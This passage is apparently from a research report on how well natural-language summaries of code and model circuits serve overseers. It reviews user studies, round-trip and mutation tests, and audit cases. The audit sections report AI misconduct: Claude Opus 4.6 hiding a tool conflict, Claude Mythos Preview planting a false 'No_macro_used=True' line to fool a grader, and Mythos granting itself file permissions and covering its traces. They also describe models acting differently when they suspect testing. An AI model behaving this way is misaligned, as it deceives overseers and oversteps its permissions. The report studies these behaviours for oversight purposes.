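Each participant saw 10 Java methods chosen at random from a set of 50. Each method was randomly shown with either its original human-written summary or one from a neural network, along with summaries of the other methods it called. Participants answered three open questions about each method, such as what would happen if a certain value changed, and rated how helpful the summary had been. Four graders marked the answers from 1 to 5, with moderate agreement. After the researchers removed incomplete and irrelevant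 answers, 1,100 remained.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average mark with human-written summaries | 3.52 |
| Average mark with machine-written summaries | 3.40 (p = 0.029) |
| Time taken | No significant difference (p = 0.30) |
| Perceived quality of the two kinds of summary | No significant difference (p = 0.108) |
| Correlation between a reader's rating and mark | −0.022 (p = 0.518) |
| Correlation between BLEU and marks | 0.140 (p = 0.0008) |
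| Correlation between ROUGE and marks | 0.151 (p = 0.0004) |

Human-written summaries helped slightly more, but readers didn't notice, and their ratings had essentially no relation to how well they understood the code. BLEU and ROUGE tracked understanding a little better, though a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the rankings. The abstract describes this as "no correlation", which loses the distinction between a very weak relationship and none, although the practical conclusion is the same for someone choosing a metric.

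The difference of 0.12 points is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the 1,100 answers suggest, because they came from only 45 people. The study also had no group without summaries, so it can't show how much either kind of summary helped. Every participant could read the code, so a poor summary would probably do more harm to an overseer, who can't read the network instead.

In a second task, omissions may have affected the code people wrote. Participants had to write a missing method for one of three data structures, using summaries of the other methods. The graph class stored its connections in a table called an adjacency matrix, which the machine-written summaries didn't mention. Only 20 per cent of participants with those summaries used the matrix, compared with 75 per cent of those with human-written ones. Stapleton and colleagues report no significant results from the writing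 tasks, so this is only an illustration.

### Rebuilding code from its description

Another way to find out what a description contains is to write a program from it and see whether the new program works. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, turned this into a test:

1. A language model describes a piece of code in at most 128 characters.
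2. The researchers delete the code and leave the description in its place.
3. The same model writes new code from the description and the surrounding lines.
4. The researchers run the tests that came with the original code. The score is the share of attempts that pass them all.

The surrounding lines may make the description unnecessary, so the researchers also calculate

lift = score with the description − score with the comment "TODO: Implement."

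On a set of short Python problems, Google's Gemini 1 Pro rebuilt 34.8 per cent of the functions when given descriptions, a lift of 19.6 points over its score without them. It could rebuild about 15 per cent without a description, probably because names like `is_palindrome` reveal the task.

Allamanis and colleagues often found that descriptions of code left out an important part of the logic. In one case, the original code adjusted some counts only when a list of recent items was full. The description explained the adjustment but omitted the condition, and the code written from it also lacked the condition.

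A good score doesn't prove that a description is complete, because tests cover only some inputs. Code written from "Returns the average of the readings, ignoring missing ones" might crash when every reading is missing and still pass if no test covered that case. A model could also get a perfect score by copying the code into the description. A low score may mean only that the model is bad at writing code.

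In *SONAR*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) reduce the first problem by generating many inputs automatically and measuring how often the original and rebuilt functions give the same output. They checked this score on 84 pairs of summaries where two of the researchers had agreed which was more correct. The score favoured the summary the researchers chose in 96 per cent of pairs. When asked to grade the summaries from their text and the code, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured that summary in 60 per cent of pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51 per cent. Ties counted as misses, so the models may have missed many pairs by giving both summaries the same grade. Even so, grades from a strong model were a much worse guide to which summary was more correct than running code written from the summaries.

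The rebuilding score also predicted how useful a summary was to other models. When models had to write a faster version of a function from its summary, the score's correlation with success was 0.59, compared with 0.07 for BLEU. Some of this advantage arises because both the score and the task involve writing code from a summary.

Dristi and Dwyer tested 11 summarisers on Python functions. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.88 for correctness, and the much smaller Phi-3.5 Mini averaged 0.82. Gemini's summaries tended to list the code's steps one by one, and Gemini could shorten them by about 58 per cent on average without changing how the function rebuilt from them behaved.

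Whole files are much harder to rebuild from a description. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash describe 11 files from a Python mathematics library and rebuild them from the descriptions. The rebuilt files passed 32 per cent of the tests on average, and four failed every test in every run. Only the shortest file, at 48 lines, passed every test in every run, and its description was 1.57 times as long as its code. Files with longer descriptions relative to their code did better (a correlation of 0.88), but these files also tended to be shorter. The four zero scores somewhat exaggerate how much the descriptions lost, because one wrong import can stop every test from running.

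The descriptions typically lost exact output text, imports from other files, and constraints such as a rule that an object must never change. Readable documentation lost even more. OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for coding agents, produced clear accounts of what each file offered to the rest of the program. On three files, code rebuilt from these accounts passed 0, 67 and 0 per cent of the tests, compared with 73, 100 and 85 per cent for code rebuilt from the researchers' own descriptions. For the two files where no tests passed, OpenWiki omitted an internal detail that most readers would never need. As with the natural language autoencoders, a text that is good for reconstruction may not be the best one for a person.

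Arman and Molybog then used an automatic search to improve the instructions for writing descriptions. The resulting instructions required exact values and the conditions under which a function returns each result, which would have exposed the hidden case in `average`. A model then had to fix a reported problem in a file it couldn't see. Its attempts passed 71 per cent of the tests on average when it had descriptions written this way, and 8 per cent when it had only the problem report. When models could read the code, descriptions gave no detectable benefit. In the largest comparison, a model solved 33 of 58 tasks without a short description and 29 with one. The quality of a description matters most when the reader can't see the file, and an overseer is in that position.

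### Changing the code and asking again

A mutation test makes a small change to a program's behaviour and checks whether its summary changes too. Two changes to `average` show what can go wrong:

- If the function returns nothing, instead of 0, when all readings are missing, the original summary still applies. It was too general to cover this case in either version.
- If `count += 1` moves out of the inner `if`, missing readings count as zeros. For 4, a missing value and 8, the function now returns 4 instead of 6. A summary that still says "ignoring missing ones" is false.

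In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to explain 12 programs and 324 altered versions of them. Two people then compared the explanations before and after each change. The change was visible in the explanation in 76.5 per cent of cases for single functions, but in only 17.3 per cent for the most complex programs, which do several things at the same time.

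GPT-4 often described what the code should have done. When a function called `get_min` returned the last element of a list instead of the first, GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest element. Another altered function printed the contents of customers' shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet: ", and GPT-4 wrote that it printed wallet balances. GPT-4 seems to have relied more on familiar names and standard algorithms than on the code. Claude can recite the heads of the name-completion circuit from memory, which creates a similar risk for circuit summaries.

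On 150 altered versions of short programs written by people, GPT-4's explanations reflected 49.3 per cent of the changes. The newer GPT-5.2's explanations reflected 85.3 per cent, missing 22 changes. GPT-5.2 also pointed out that something was wrong with the code in nearly half of the cases it caught. Khatib and colleagues didn't test it on the complex programs where GPT-4 had done worst.

The method makes errors easier to spot than they would be in practice. The judges had two explanations and knew that the code had changed, but an overseer gets one explanation and no such warning. The method also counts every omission as a failure, including harmless ones.

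Researchers could apply the same test to circuit summaries by altering the circuit data, for example by exchanging the effects of two heads, and asking for a new sentence. Haklay and colleagues did something similar when they scrambled the experimental results they gave to Claude. If the sentence stays the same after a large change, the writer is probably relying on something other than the data, or the sentence is too general to reflect the change.

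### Comments that no longer match the code

A correct summary can become false when the code changes and nobody updates the text. In *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to judge whether comments in Apache Software Foundation projects still matched the code after each change. Changes that left an outdated comment were about 1.5 times as likely as consistent ones to be followed by a new bug within a week, and the association was weaker over two weeks. The outdated comments may not have caused the bugs, since a programmer in a hurry might both neglect a comment and make mistakes.

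A mismatch between a comment and its code doesn't show which of them is wrong. Radmanesh and colleagues describe an earlier study by Tan and others that found 60 mismatches in four large projects, including Linux. In 33 of them the comment was right and the code had a bug, while in the other 27 the comment was wrong.

Comments can also mislead language models. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested repair models with comments generated from the faulty code. These comments didn't help and sometimes made the repairs worse, because they described the bug as if it were intended. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that outdated comments and misleading names can affect the code, reviews and tests that models write.

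An outdated summary can cause errors that are hard to see. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. In one project, the file gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs. It ran no tests, but a step the agents had added to shorten the output made the computer report success. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its own repair tested nothing.

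The agents nearly always recovered and fixed the bug, and the outdated line added only about two steps to each Sonnet run. But no agent corrected the file, so the same problem would recur in later runs. The effect also depended on the task. Agents never followed another outdated line, which gave the location of some code, because their tasks didn't require it.

Summaries of circuits can go out of date in the same way when a developer retrains a model. The agents could see that a folder was missing, but someone who reads an old sentence about a refusal circuit gets no such warning if the retrained model now uses a different mechanism to refuse.

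### Where the comparison breaks down

Programs often have a specification, which states what they should do. It may be a document, a set of tests or just the programmer's intention, and it lets people distinguish a bug from an inaccurate comment. GPT-5.2 could identify some altered programs as faulty because algorithms such as merge sort have a correct version. A developer may specify how a whole model should behave, for instance that it should refuse certain requests. But nobody specified what head 9.9 of GPT-2 small should do, so there is no intended design to consult if a summary and a circuit disagree.

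Arman and Molybog give an example of how much a specification can add. A program for controlling access applied its rules in the order it received them, but its designers intended a rule that denied access to override an equally important one that allowed it. OpenWiki correctly described what the code did. A model given that description failed every time to add a function that worked as the designers intended, but it succeeded every time when the description included their intention. Anyone summarising a circuit can describe only what it does.

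A circuit also has no agreed boundary. The function `average` starts and ends at particular lines, so everyone who summarises it describes the same ten lines. Researchers looking for a name-completion circuit must decide which components belong to it, and two subnetworks that both do the task may share only 4 per cent of their connections. Two summaries may therefore conflict even though each is faithful to the analysis behind it.

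Even a perfect round-trip score would leave a circuit summary largely untested, because the score measures behaviour and not mechanism. A programmer could rebuild `average` by deleting the missing values and then dividing the sum by the number that remained. With the same rule for an empty list, this version would pass every test, although it works differently from the original. That difference is usually fine for a program, but a circuit summary is supposed to explain how the network gets its answer. Code written from the summary "GPT-2 small picks the name that appears only once" would give the right name on ordinary prompts, whichever attention heads the model uses.

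The 84 small transformers that Khan and colleagues used to test automatic explanations are a partial exception, because the programs they were based on gave each part an intended role.

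## Experiments with people who use explanations

Another way to test an explanation is to see what people can do with it. Researchers have asked people to answer questions about an explanation, predict what a model will do next, and make decisions with the model's help. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others.

### Explaining circuits to students

The study closest to circuit summaries for overseers concerns ELIA, a web application that turns analyses of a language model into plain language for non-experts. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, describe the tool and a trial of it. ELIA analyses OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and has a page for each of three methods:

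- attribution, which estimates how much each word of the prompt influenced the output;
- function vectors, which compare the model's internal state with its average state on known kinds of task, such as naming capitals;
- circuit tracing, a much smaller version of the method behind the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes images and text as input, writes an explanation on each page from the charts and some of the underlying data. For the prompt "The capital of France is", its explanation links the circuit's early layers to grammar and country-related terms, and the late layers to geographical knowledge.

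Eighteen undergraduate computer science students, most of them novice or intermediate users of language models, spent about an hour with ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices averaged 0.95, intermediates 0.98 and experts 1.00. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that ELIA made the material easier to understand for people at all levels.

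These numbers are weak evidence for that. Each student answered nine questions, so novices missed about half a question on average and experts missed none. The test was too easy to separate people who understood the material well from people who understood it adequately. The sample was also small. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, and a rough 95 per cent interval around 0.30 runs from −0.2 to 0.7, so experience might have made no difference or a large one. Eidt and Feldhus report no comparison with students who saw the charts without the text, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. The students also often relied on the facilitator for context, which someone reading a report alone could not do.

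A harder test of this kind would still measure only whether students had understood the explanation. They could answer every question correctly even if the explanation was wrong about OLMo-2.

ELIA checks its explanations separately. Qwen splits its own text into claims, and a program compares them with the data from the analysis. For circuits, this process verified 297 of 308 claims, or between 96 and 98 per cent depending on the view. These percentages measure only fidelity to the analysis, and they don't establish even that for every claim, because Qwen judges the plausibility of claims that contain nothing the program can look up. Some of the claims it accepted would pass for almost any prompt. It accepted a statement that early layers encode the basic elements of the text because this matched a "general principle" about early layers. It accepted a statement about the model's strong confidence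 on similar grounds, although that confidence can be read from the model's output probabilities.

Claims about particular features pass if they match the features' labels, which Qwen also wrote. According to one verified claim, a layer 31 feature for country names probably played a crucial role in producing "Paris". The evidence listed is that a feature with that label was active, which does not show that it had any effect.

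Eidt and Feldhus also intervened on OLMo-2. On a set of example prompts, removing the traced features and paths changed the output's probability much more than removing random ones. This is evidence that the graphs identify parts of the network that matter for the output, but it doesn't show that the sentences correctly describe what those parts do.

### Predicting what a model will do

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) varied the quality of explanations, which ELIA's trial did not. This small laboratory study of a music recommender varied how truthful the explanations were and how much of the system they covered, then measured how accurately people understood the recommender. Completeness mattered more than truthfulness, but people found very untruthful explanations more demanding and lost trust in them. If this carried over to circuits, adding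 missing details to a summary would often help an overseer more than making the existing details more precise. But an overseer may have no way to check the summary, as a listener can by comparing a recommender's explanations with its recommendations.

A more direct measure of understanding is simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs. In a forward test, people study explained examples and predict the model's output on other inputs. In a counterfactual test, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict what the model will do when the input changes.

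Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 trained undergraduates, who gave 2,166 responses. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the models' outputs first without explanations and then again with them. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so a student who always gave the true answer would do no better than chance.

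They compared five kinds of explanation, including these three:

- LIME lists the features that pushed the model towards or away from its output, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a condition under which the output almost always stays the same.
- A prototype is a similar case that the model has already learned.

LIME raised people's accuracy on the income task by 11 percentage points, from about 71 per cent. Prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 10 points, from about 63 per cent. No method clearly helped with film reviews. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons by grouping the same responses in two ways, and only the LIME and prototype gains were significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result. The confidence intervals were wide, so some of the other methods may also have helped, but the study gives little reason to assume that an explanation improves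 people's predictions.

In one example, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict how the model would classify a version with three words changed, including "bittersweet", which became "teary". The model classified it as negative. Anchor's explanation covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help the students predict this. A circuit summary of the form "A causes the answer" has the same limitation for an overseer who wants to know what happens without A.

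In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the counterfactual test to language models' explanations of their own answers. GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca, explaining that the sandwich contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 also thinks pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, GPT-4 answered that it is not hard to find.

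The researchers had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Readers worked out what answer the explanation implied for each question, if it implied one. The main score was

precision = implied answers that match the model's real answers ÷ all implied answers

On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. As a check, the researchers made a model defend the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent. Ordinary explanations therefore contained information about the models' behaviour, but about one in five predictions based on them was wrong.

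Precision also leaves out questions that the explanation doesn't settle. In the largest set of yes-or-no questions, about 41 per cent were of this kind, even though the question writers had tried to avoid them. An explanation can therefore score well by implying very little. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues also measured generality, which is higher when an explanation settles a more varied set of questions.

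Both GPT models are now old, and newer ones may describe their behaviour better. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same test, counterfactual simulation, to compare models' own rationales with explanations that put feature weights into words.

### Good predictions and false mechanisms

Predicting a model's ordinary outputs, like rebuilding a program from its summary, tests an account of its behaviour, not its mechanism. Someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's incorrect explanation that it carries the 1 when adding 36 and 59 would still predict its answers to most simple sums correctly. To test a summary of a mechanism, researchers would have to ask readers to predict the effect of an intervention, such as suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6.

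A reader can also learn the explanation without learning the model. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a study of explanations for models that use tables of data, distinguishes between predictions that match the AI's output and predictions that match the output implied by the explanation's simplified account. When the two outputs differ, a user who predicts the second has understood the explanation but is wrong about the AI. ELIA's multiple-choice questions could not reveal this kind of error.

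People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for either test. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For film reviews, a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points, so a modest relationship is still possible. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between precision and how factually correct and coherent people thought an explanation was. Programmers' ratings of code summaries likewise did not indicate how well they understood the code. An overseer who finds a circuit summary clear and convincing has therefore learned little about whether it will lead to correct predictions.

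### Noticing when the model is wrong

Someone who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. In the first three, people saw a model that used either two or eight features of the apartment, with or without its formula.

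The formula was the model itself, a weighted sum, so it was a complete and exact explanation. People who saw the two-feature version were the best at predicting the model's output, but they were no more likely to follow its predictions, even when doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

Showing people the formula did harm when the model made a large error. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the formula could see the cause of this error, but they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction.

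This happened in three of the four experiments. In the other one, people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. The final experiment added a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people's estimates improved and the formula no longer made a significant difference. The researchers suspect that the formula had given people too much information and distracted them from the apartment.

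The warning resembles one of the six kinds of causal detail, the inputs on which an account holds. In this experiment, a sentence about an unusual input was more useful than an exact account of the mechanism. But someone had to know in advance which apartments were unusual, and with a language model, identifying unusual inputs is often the hard part. The participants were members of the public recruited online for a small payment, and a professional overseer with a week to decide might behave differently.

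Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied a more common arrangement, in which an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Most earlier studies had used an AI that was much more accurate than people, so an explanation could improve results just by making people agree with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to an average person's. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

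On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. When the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer, they reached 88 per cent, which was not significantly different. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the other tasks either.

That average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, people accepted the AI's answer more often when it came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was right, so explanations improved their accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation were 5 per cent more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people working alone judged those reviews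 correctly, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make participants wary.

In an experiment with beer reviews, people preferred explanations that did not significantly improve their accuracy. Seventy per cent found the AI's help useful when it highlighted words chosen by an expert and, in doubtful cases, also highlighted evidence for the other answer. When it showed only its confidence, 57 per cent found it useful.

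### The effort of checking

Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer from an AI. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of being right, and an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

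In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could find the mistake.

| Explanation | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted path, easy or medium maze | No clear change |
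| Highlighted path, hard maze | Lower |
| Path in words ("left, up, right"), any maze | No difference from no explanation |
| Highlighted path that turns blue after crossing a wall, hard maze | None of the 15 people accepted a wrong exit |

A larger reward also helped. People accepted fewer wrong exits in hard mazes when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one.

These results qualify those of Bansal and colleagues. Checking a written argument about a logic question can take as much effort as answering the question. Of the people who mentioned using explanations on that task, only 2 per cent reported using them to check the AI, compared with 17 per cent on the review tasks, where the explanations were highlighted words. Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make errors easy to see, but most of the explanations that researchers had tested did not make errors easy to see.

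A circuit summary is a difficult case by this standard. The task is hard, which favours explanations, and the stakes may be high. But the maze was on the screen next to the path, whereas an overseer can't see the network to compare it with the sentence. "Head 4 in layer 9 copies the city's name" would read the same if it were false. Directions are an especially awkward way to describe a route, so the failure of the written paths doesn't mean that prose is always a poor medium. But prose would need an equivalent of the blue line, such as "but when we removed this head, the behaviour continued".

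A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Guo and colleagues, pooled 370 results on decisions that people made with AI. About half of these involved an explanation, and on average explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

### What an explanation is worth

An average of zero could mean that the explanations contained nothing useful, that people already knew what was in them, or that people failed to use them. Guo and colleagues offer a way to separate these possibilities. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each situation occurs, draws every valid conclusion from the information available, and always picks the option with the best expected result. The value of a piece of information V is then

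value of V = R(V) − R(nothing)

R(V) is this decision-maker's average payoff after seeing V. R(nothing) is the average payoff from the best single choice for someone who knows only how common each situation is.

Suppose an overseer must decide whether to release a model after engineers have switched off part A, which produced a dangerous answer. In 40 per cent of such models a spare part takes over, so the danger remains. The payoffs follow Guo and colleagues' example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A safe release is worth 1, a dangerous release is worth 0, and holding the model back is worth 0.5.

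Without more information, releasing is worth 0.6 on average and holding back is worth 0.5, so the best choice is always to release. An account of the circuit can improve on this only by revealing which models have a spare:

| What the overseer sees | Best average payoff | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual model | 0.6 | 0 |
| "A causes the answer", for every model | 0.6 | 0 |
| A sentence that mentions the spare in half of the cases where there is one | 0.7 | 0.1 |
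| The full finding, which always reveals a spare | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the overseer releases the 60 per cent of models without a spare and holds back the rest, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. In the row above, the overseer holds back the 20 per cent of models whose sentence mentions a spare. Three-quarters of the other 80 per cent are safe, so releasing them is worth 0.75 each, and the total is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7.

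The summary "A causes the answer" is useless here, even if it is true of every model, because it would be the same whether or not the model has a backup for A.

The values in the table are upper limits, and real people may do worse. Guo and colleagues therefore define a behavioural value, the difference in people's actual average payoff with and without the explanation. Suppose overseers without an explanation always release, and overseers who receive the full finding overlook the spare half the time. The second group's average payoff is then 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. The behavioural value is 0.1, half the maximum of 0.2, and the remedy is to present the finding better rather than to do more research on the circuit.

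A third measure, the human-complementary value, covers the case where people already know most of what the explanation could tell them. It compares an ideal decision-maker's payoff when they have all the available information to their payoff when they know only what real people decided without the explanation. If the two payoffs are close, no explanation can add much.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from an input and a model's prediction has no extra value for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such an explanation can help only people who can't extract everything from the input themselves. A circuit summary, however, can give most overseers new information, because it comes from experiments on a network they can't inspect. By the same reasoning, a sentence written only from the full finding can never be worth more than that finding to an ideal reader, although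 it could be worth more to a tired one.

### Two earlier studies, measured again

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to the review tasks from Bansal and colleagues and to a study by Lai and Tan in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Words that influenced the AI | +10 (95% interval 7 to 13) |
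| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Randomly highlighted words | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

The explanations for book and beer reviews added almost no information about the right answer to what people's own judgements already contained. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the study. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, so explanations could help them more.

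The random highlights contained no information about why the AI had reached its answer, yet they improved accuracy almost as much as the real explanations. Bansal and colleagues report that in this study people alone were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent. Any highlighting may have made people trust the AI more, which improves accuracy when the AI is much better than they are. A behavioural value can therefore show that an explanation improved decisions without showing that people learned anything from it.

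The third demonstration comes closer to what an overseer does. Guo and colleagues trained one small transformer on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. The task was to judge, from a prompt and a model's continuation, whether the model had been trained on the toxic comments. Some versions also included a language model's one- or two-sentence descriptions of one to five features.

An ideal decision-maker could get about 96 per cent of the possible gain from three descriptions. The actual reader was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model standing in for people, and its accuracy improved much less: not at all with one or two descriptions, by 2 percentage points with three and by 4 points with five. So a few short descriptions of a network's internals can contain most of what a decision requires while the reader fails to extract it. It is unknown whether a person would have done better.

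### Sentence against full account

None of these experiments compared decisions about a model between people given a one-sentence circuit summary and people given a fuller account. The students in ELIA read explanations of circuits but did not have to make a decision about the model. The audit required a decision about a model, but it had no human participants, and its explanations described individual features rather than circuits.

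The existing results don't settle how such a comparison would turn out. Kulesza and colleagues' results suggest that the fuller account would serve the overseer better because it is more complete. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results suggest that an overseer might miss the one important fact among the details, as people missed the extra bathrooms. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect the outcome to depend on how much work it takes to find that fact.

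Researchers could run the experiment on small transformers built with a known mechanism, some of them with a backup head. Participants would decide whether switching off the named head makes the model safe to release, and the researchers would check each decision by switching off that head. One group would read "Head A causes the answer", and another would read all six kinds of causal detail. A third group should read the short sentence plus the result of switching off the head, because a summary with an intermediate amount of detail may work best.

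## Summaries of model internals in audits and incident reports

AI companies now cite findings about model internals when they decide whether to release a model and when they explain why one misbehaved. Outsiders who judge those decisions often have only the company's written account. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment in its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked solely from the Risk Report.

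The exact wording of these reports matters. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, needed a clarification within three days of publication that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of the monitoring system. Anyone who read only the first version could have assumed that the tests covered the full system.

### The tool that returned 492

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one example. A user asked Opus to use a code tool to solve a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told it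 to report results accurately.

An overseer might receive either of these summaries:

- "The model represented deception when it misreported the tool's result."
- "The model relied on an answer it had already computed."

Both sentences draw on the evidence. The natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text, produced explanations that mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect. They also suggested that Opus had computed 491 in advance and gone back to that answer. But an overseer who read the first sentence might delay the release and look for other things the model conceals, while the same overseer might respond to the second by asking for more training on what to do when a tool's answer looks wrong.

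The evidence favours the second summary because the references to deception appeared only at the token where Opus misreported the answer. If Opus had been planning to deceive the user, some sign should have appeared earlier, just as "rabbit" appeared at the line break before the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned a deception. The first summary leaves out where the references appeared, which is the main reason to doubt that summary.

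An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one output, supported the same explanation. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was still reading the problem. When it answered, the model drew on both the tool's 492 and, more strongly, this early result. The graph doesn't depend on the autoencoder's text, so the agreement between the two methods is some further evidence for the explanation.

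Still, the graph explains where 491 came from better than why Opus didn't mention 492, because graphs tend to explain omissions poorly. The two summaries could also both be true, since Opus could have relied on its earlier answer and knowingly left out the conflict. The lack of earlier references to deception is fairly weak evidence, because the autoencoder can miss things. In another of the paper's tests, Opus wrote that it suspected a test, but the explanations at neighbouring tokens did not include this suspicion.

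The researchers report no intervention on this example, such as suppressing the "91" features to see whether Opus then gives 492. An easier check would be to give Opus a problem it can't solve without the tool. If the stored answer explains the behaviour, Opus should report the tool's figure even when that figure is wrong.

A more complete summary can still be short: "Opus gave its own correct answer instead of the tool's wrong one and didn't mention the conflict. It had probably computed the answer beforehand and detected the mismatch only as it replied, but the researchers haven't confirmed this by intervention."

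### Motives are harder to check than causes

In the same audit, an explanation led the researchers to something they could verify. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and well before the reply began, the explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker. Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka", the most obvious clue in the message, to "champagne". They found the same pattern in four other transcripts, each with a different language.

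Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. An overseer can act on this finding even if half of the details in the autoencoder's explanations were false, because the evidence is in the training data.

During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task with an instruction not to use macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Explanations of the model's internals described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. Anyone who reads the script can see that the line is false, but there is no such check for the motive, which is all the explanations add. The paper says the explanations "suggest" this motive. Anthropic's public post, which seems to refer to the same case,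 says they "revealed" that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection.

Press coverage of another case from the same model went further. Mythos Preview had added code that gave it permission to edit a file, then removed the traces and described the removal as harmless tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and that an autoencoder's description included "cleanup to avoid detection". The article says this evidence suggests that the model knew it was breaking the rules, but the headline omits "suggests". The article also includes Anthropic's statement that such behaviour was extremely rare.

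Transformer's reading may well be right, since the behaviour itself looks like a cover-up. But a representation of concealment could also mean that the model recognised how its action would look. The 492 case was similarly ambiguous, and the researchers needed token positions and a second method to favour one reading.

### Measuring suspicion that the model doesn't voice

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Overseers who rely on safety tests therefore want to know how often this happens, including when the model doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this in Opus 4.6:

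1. Choose 50 tokens at random from the model's side of a conversation.
2. Use the autoencoder to produce an explanation at each one.
3. Have a language model judge whether any explanation shows awareness of a test, and not just a task that looks like an exam question.
4. Count the conversation as aware if at least one of the 50 does.

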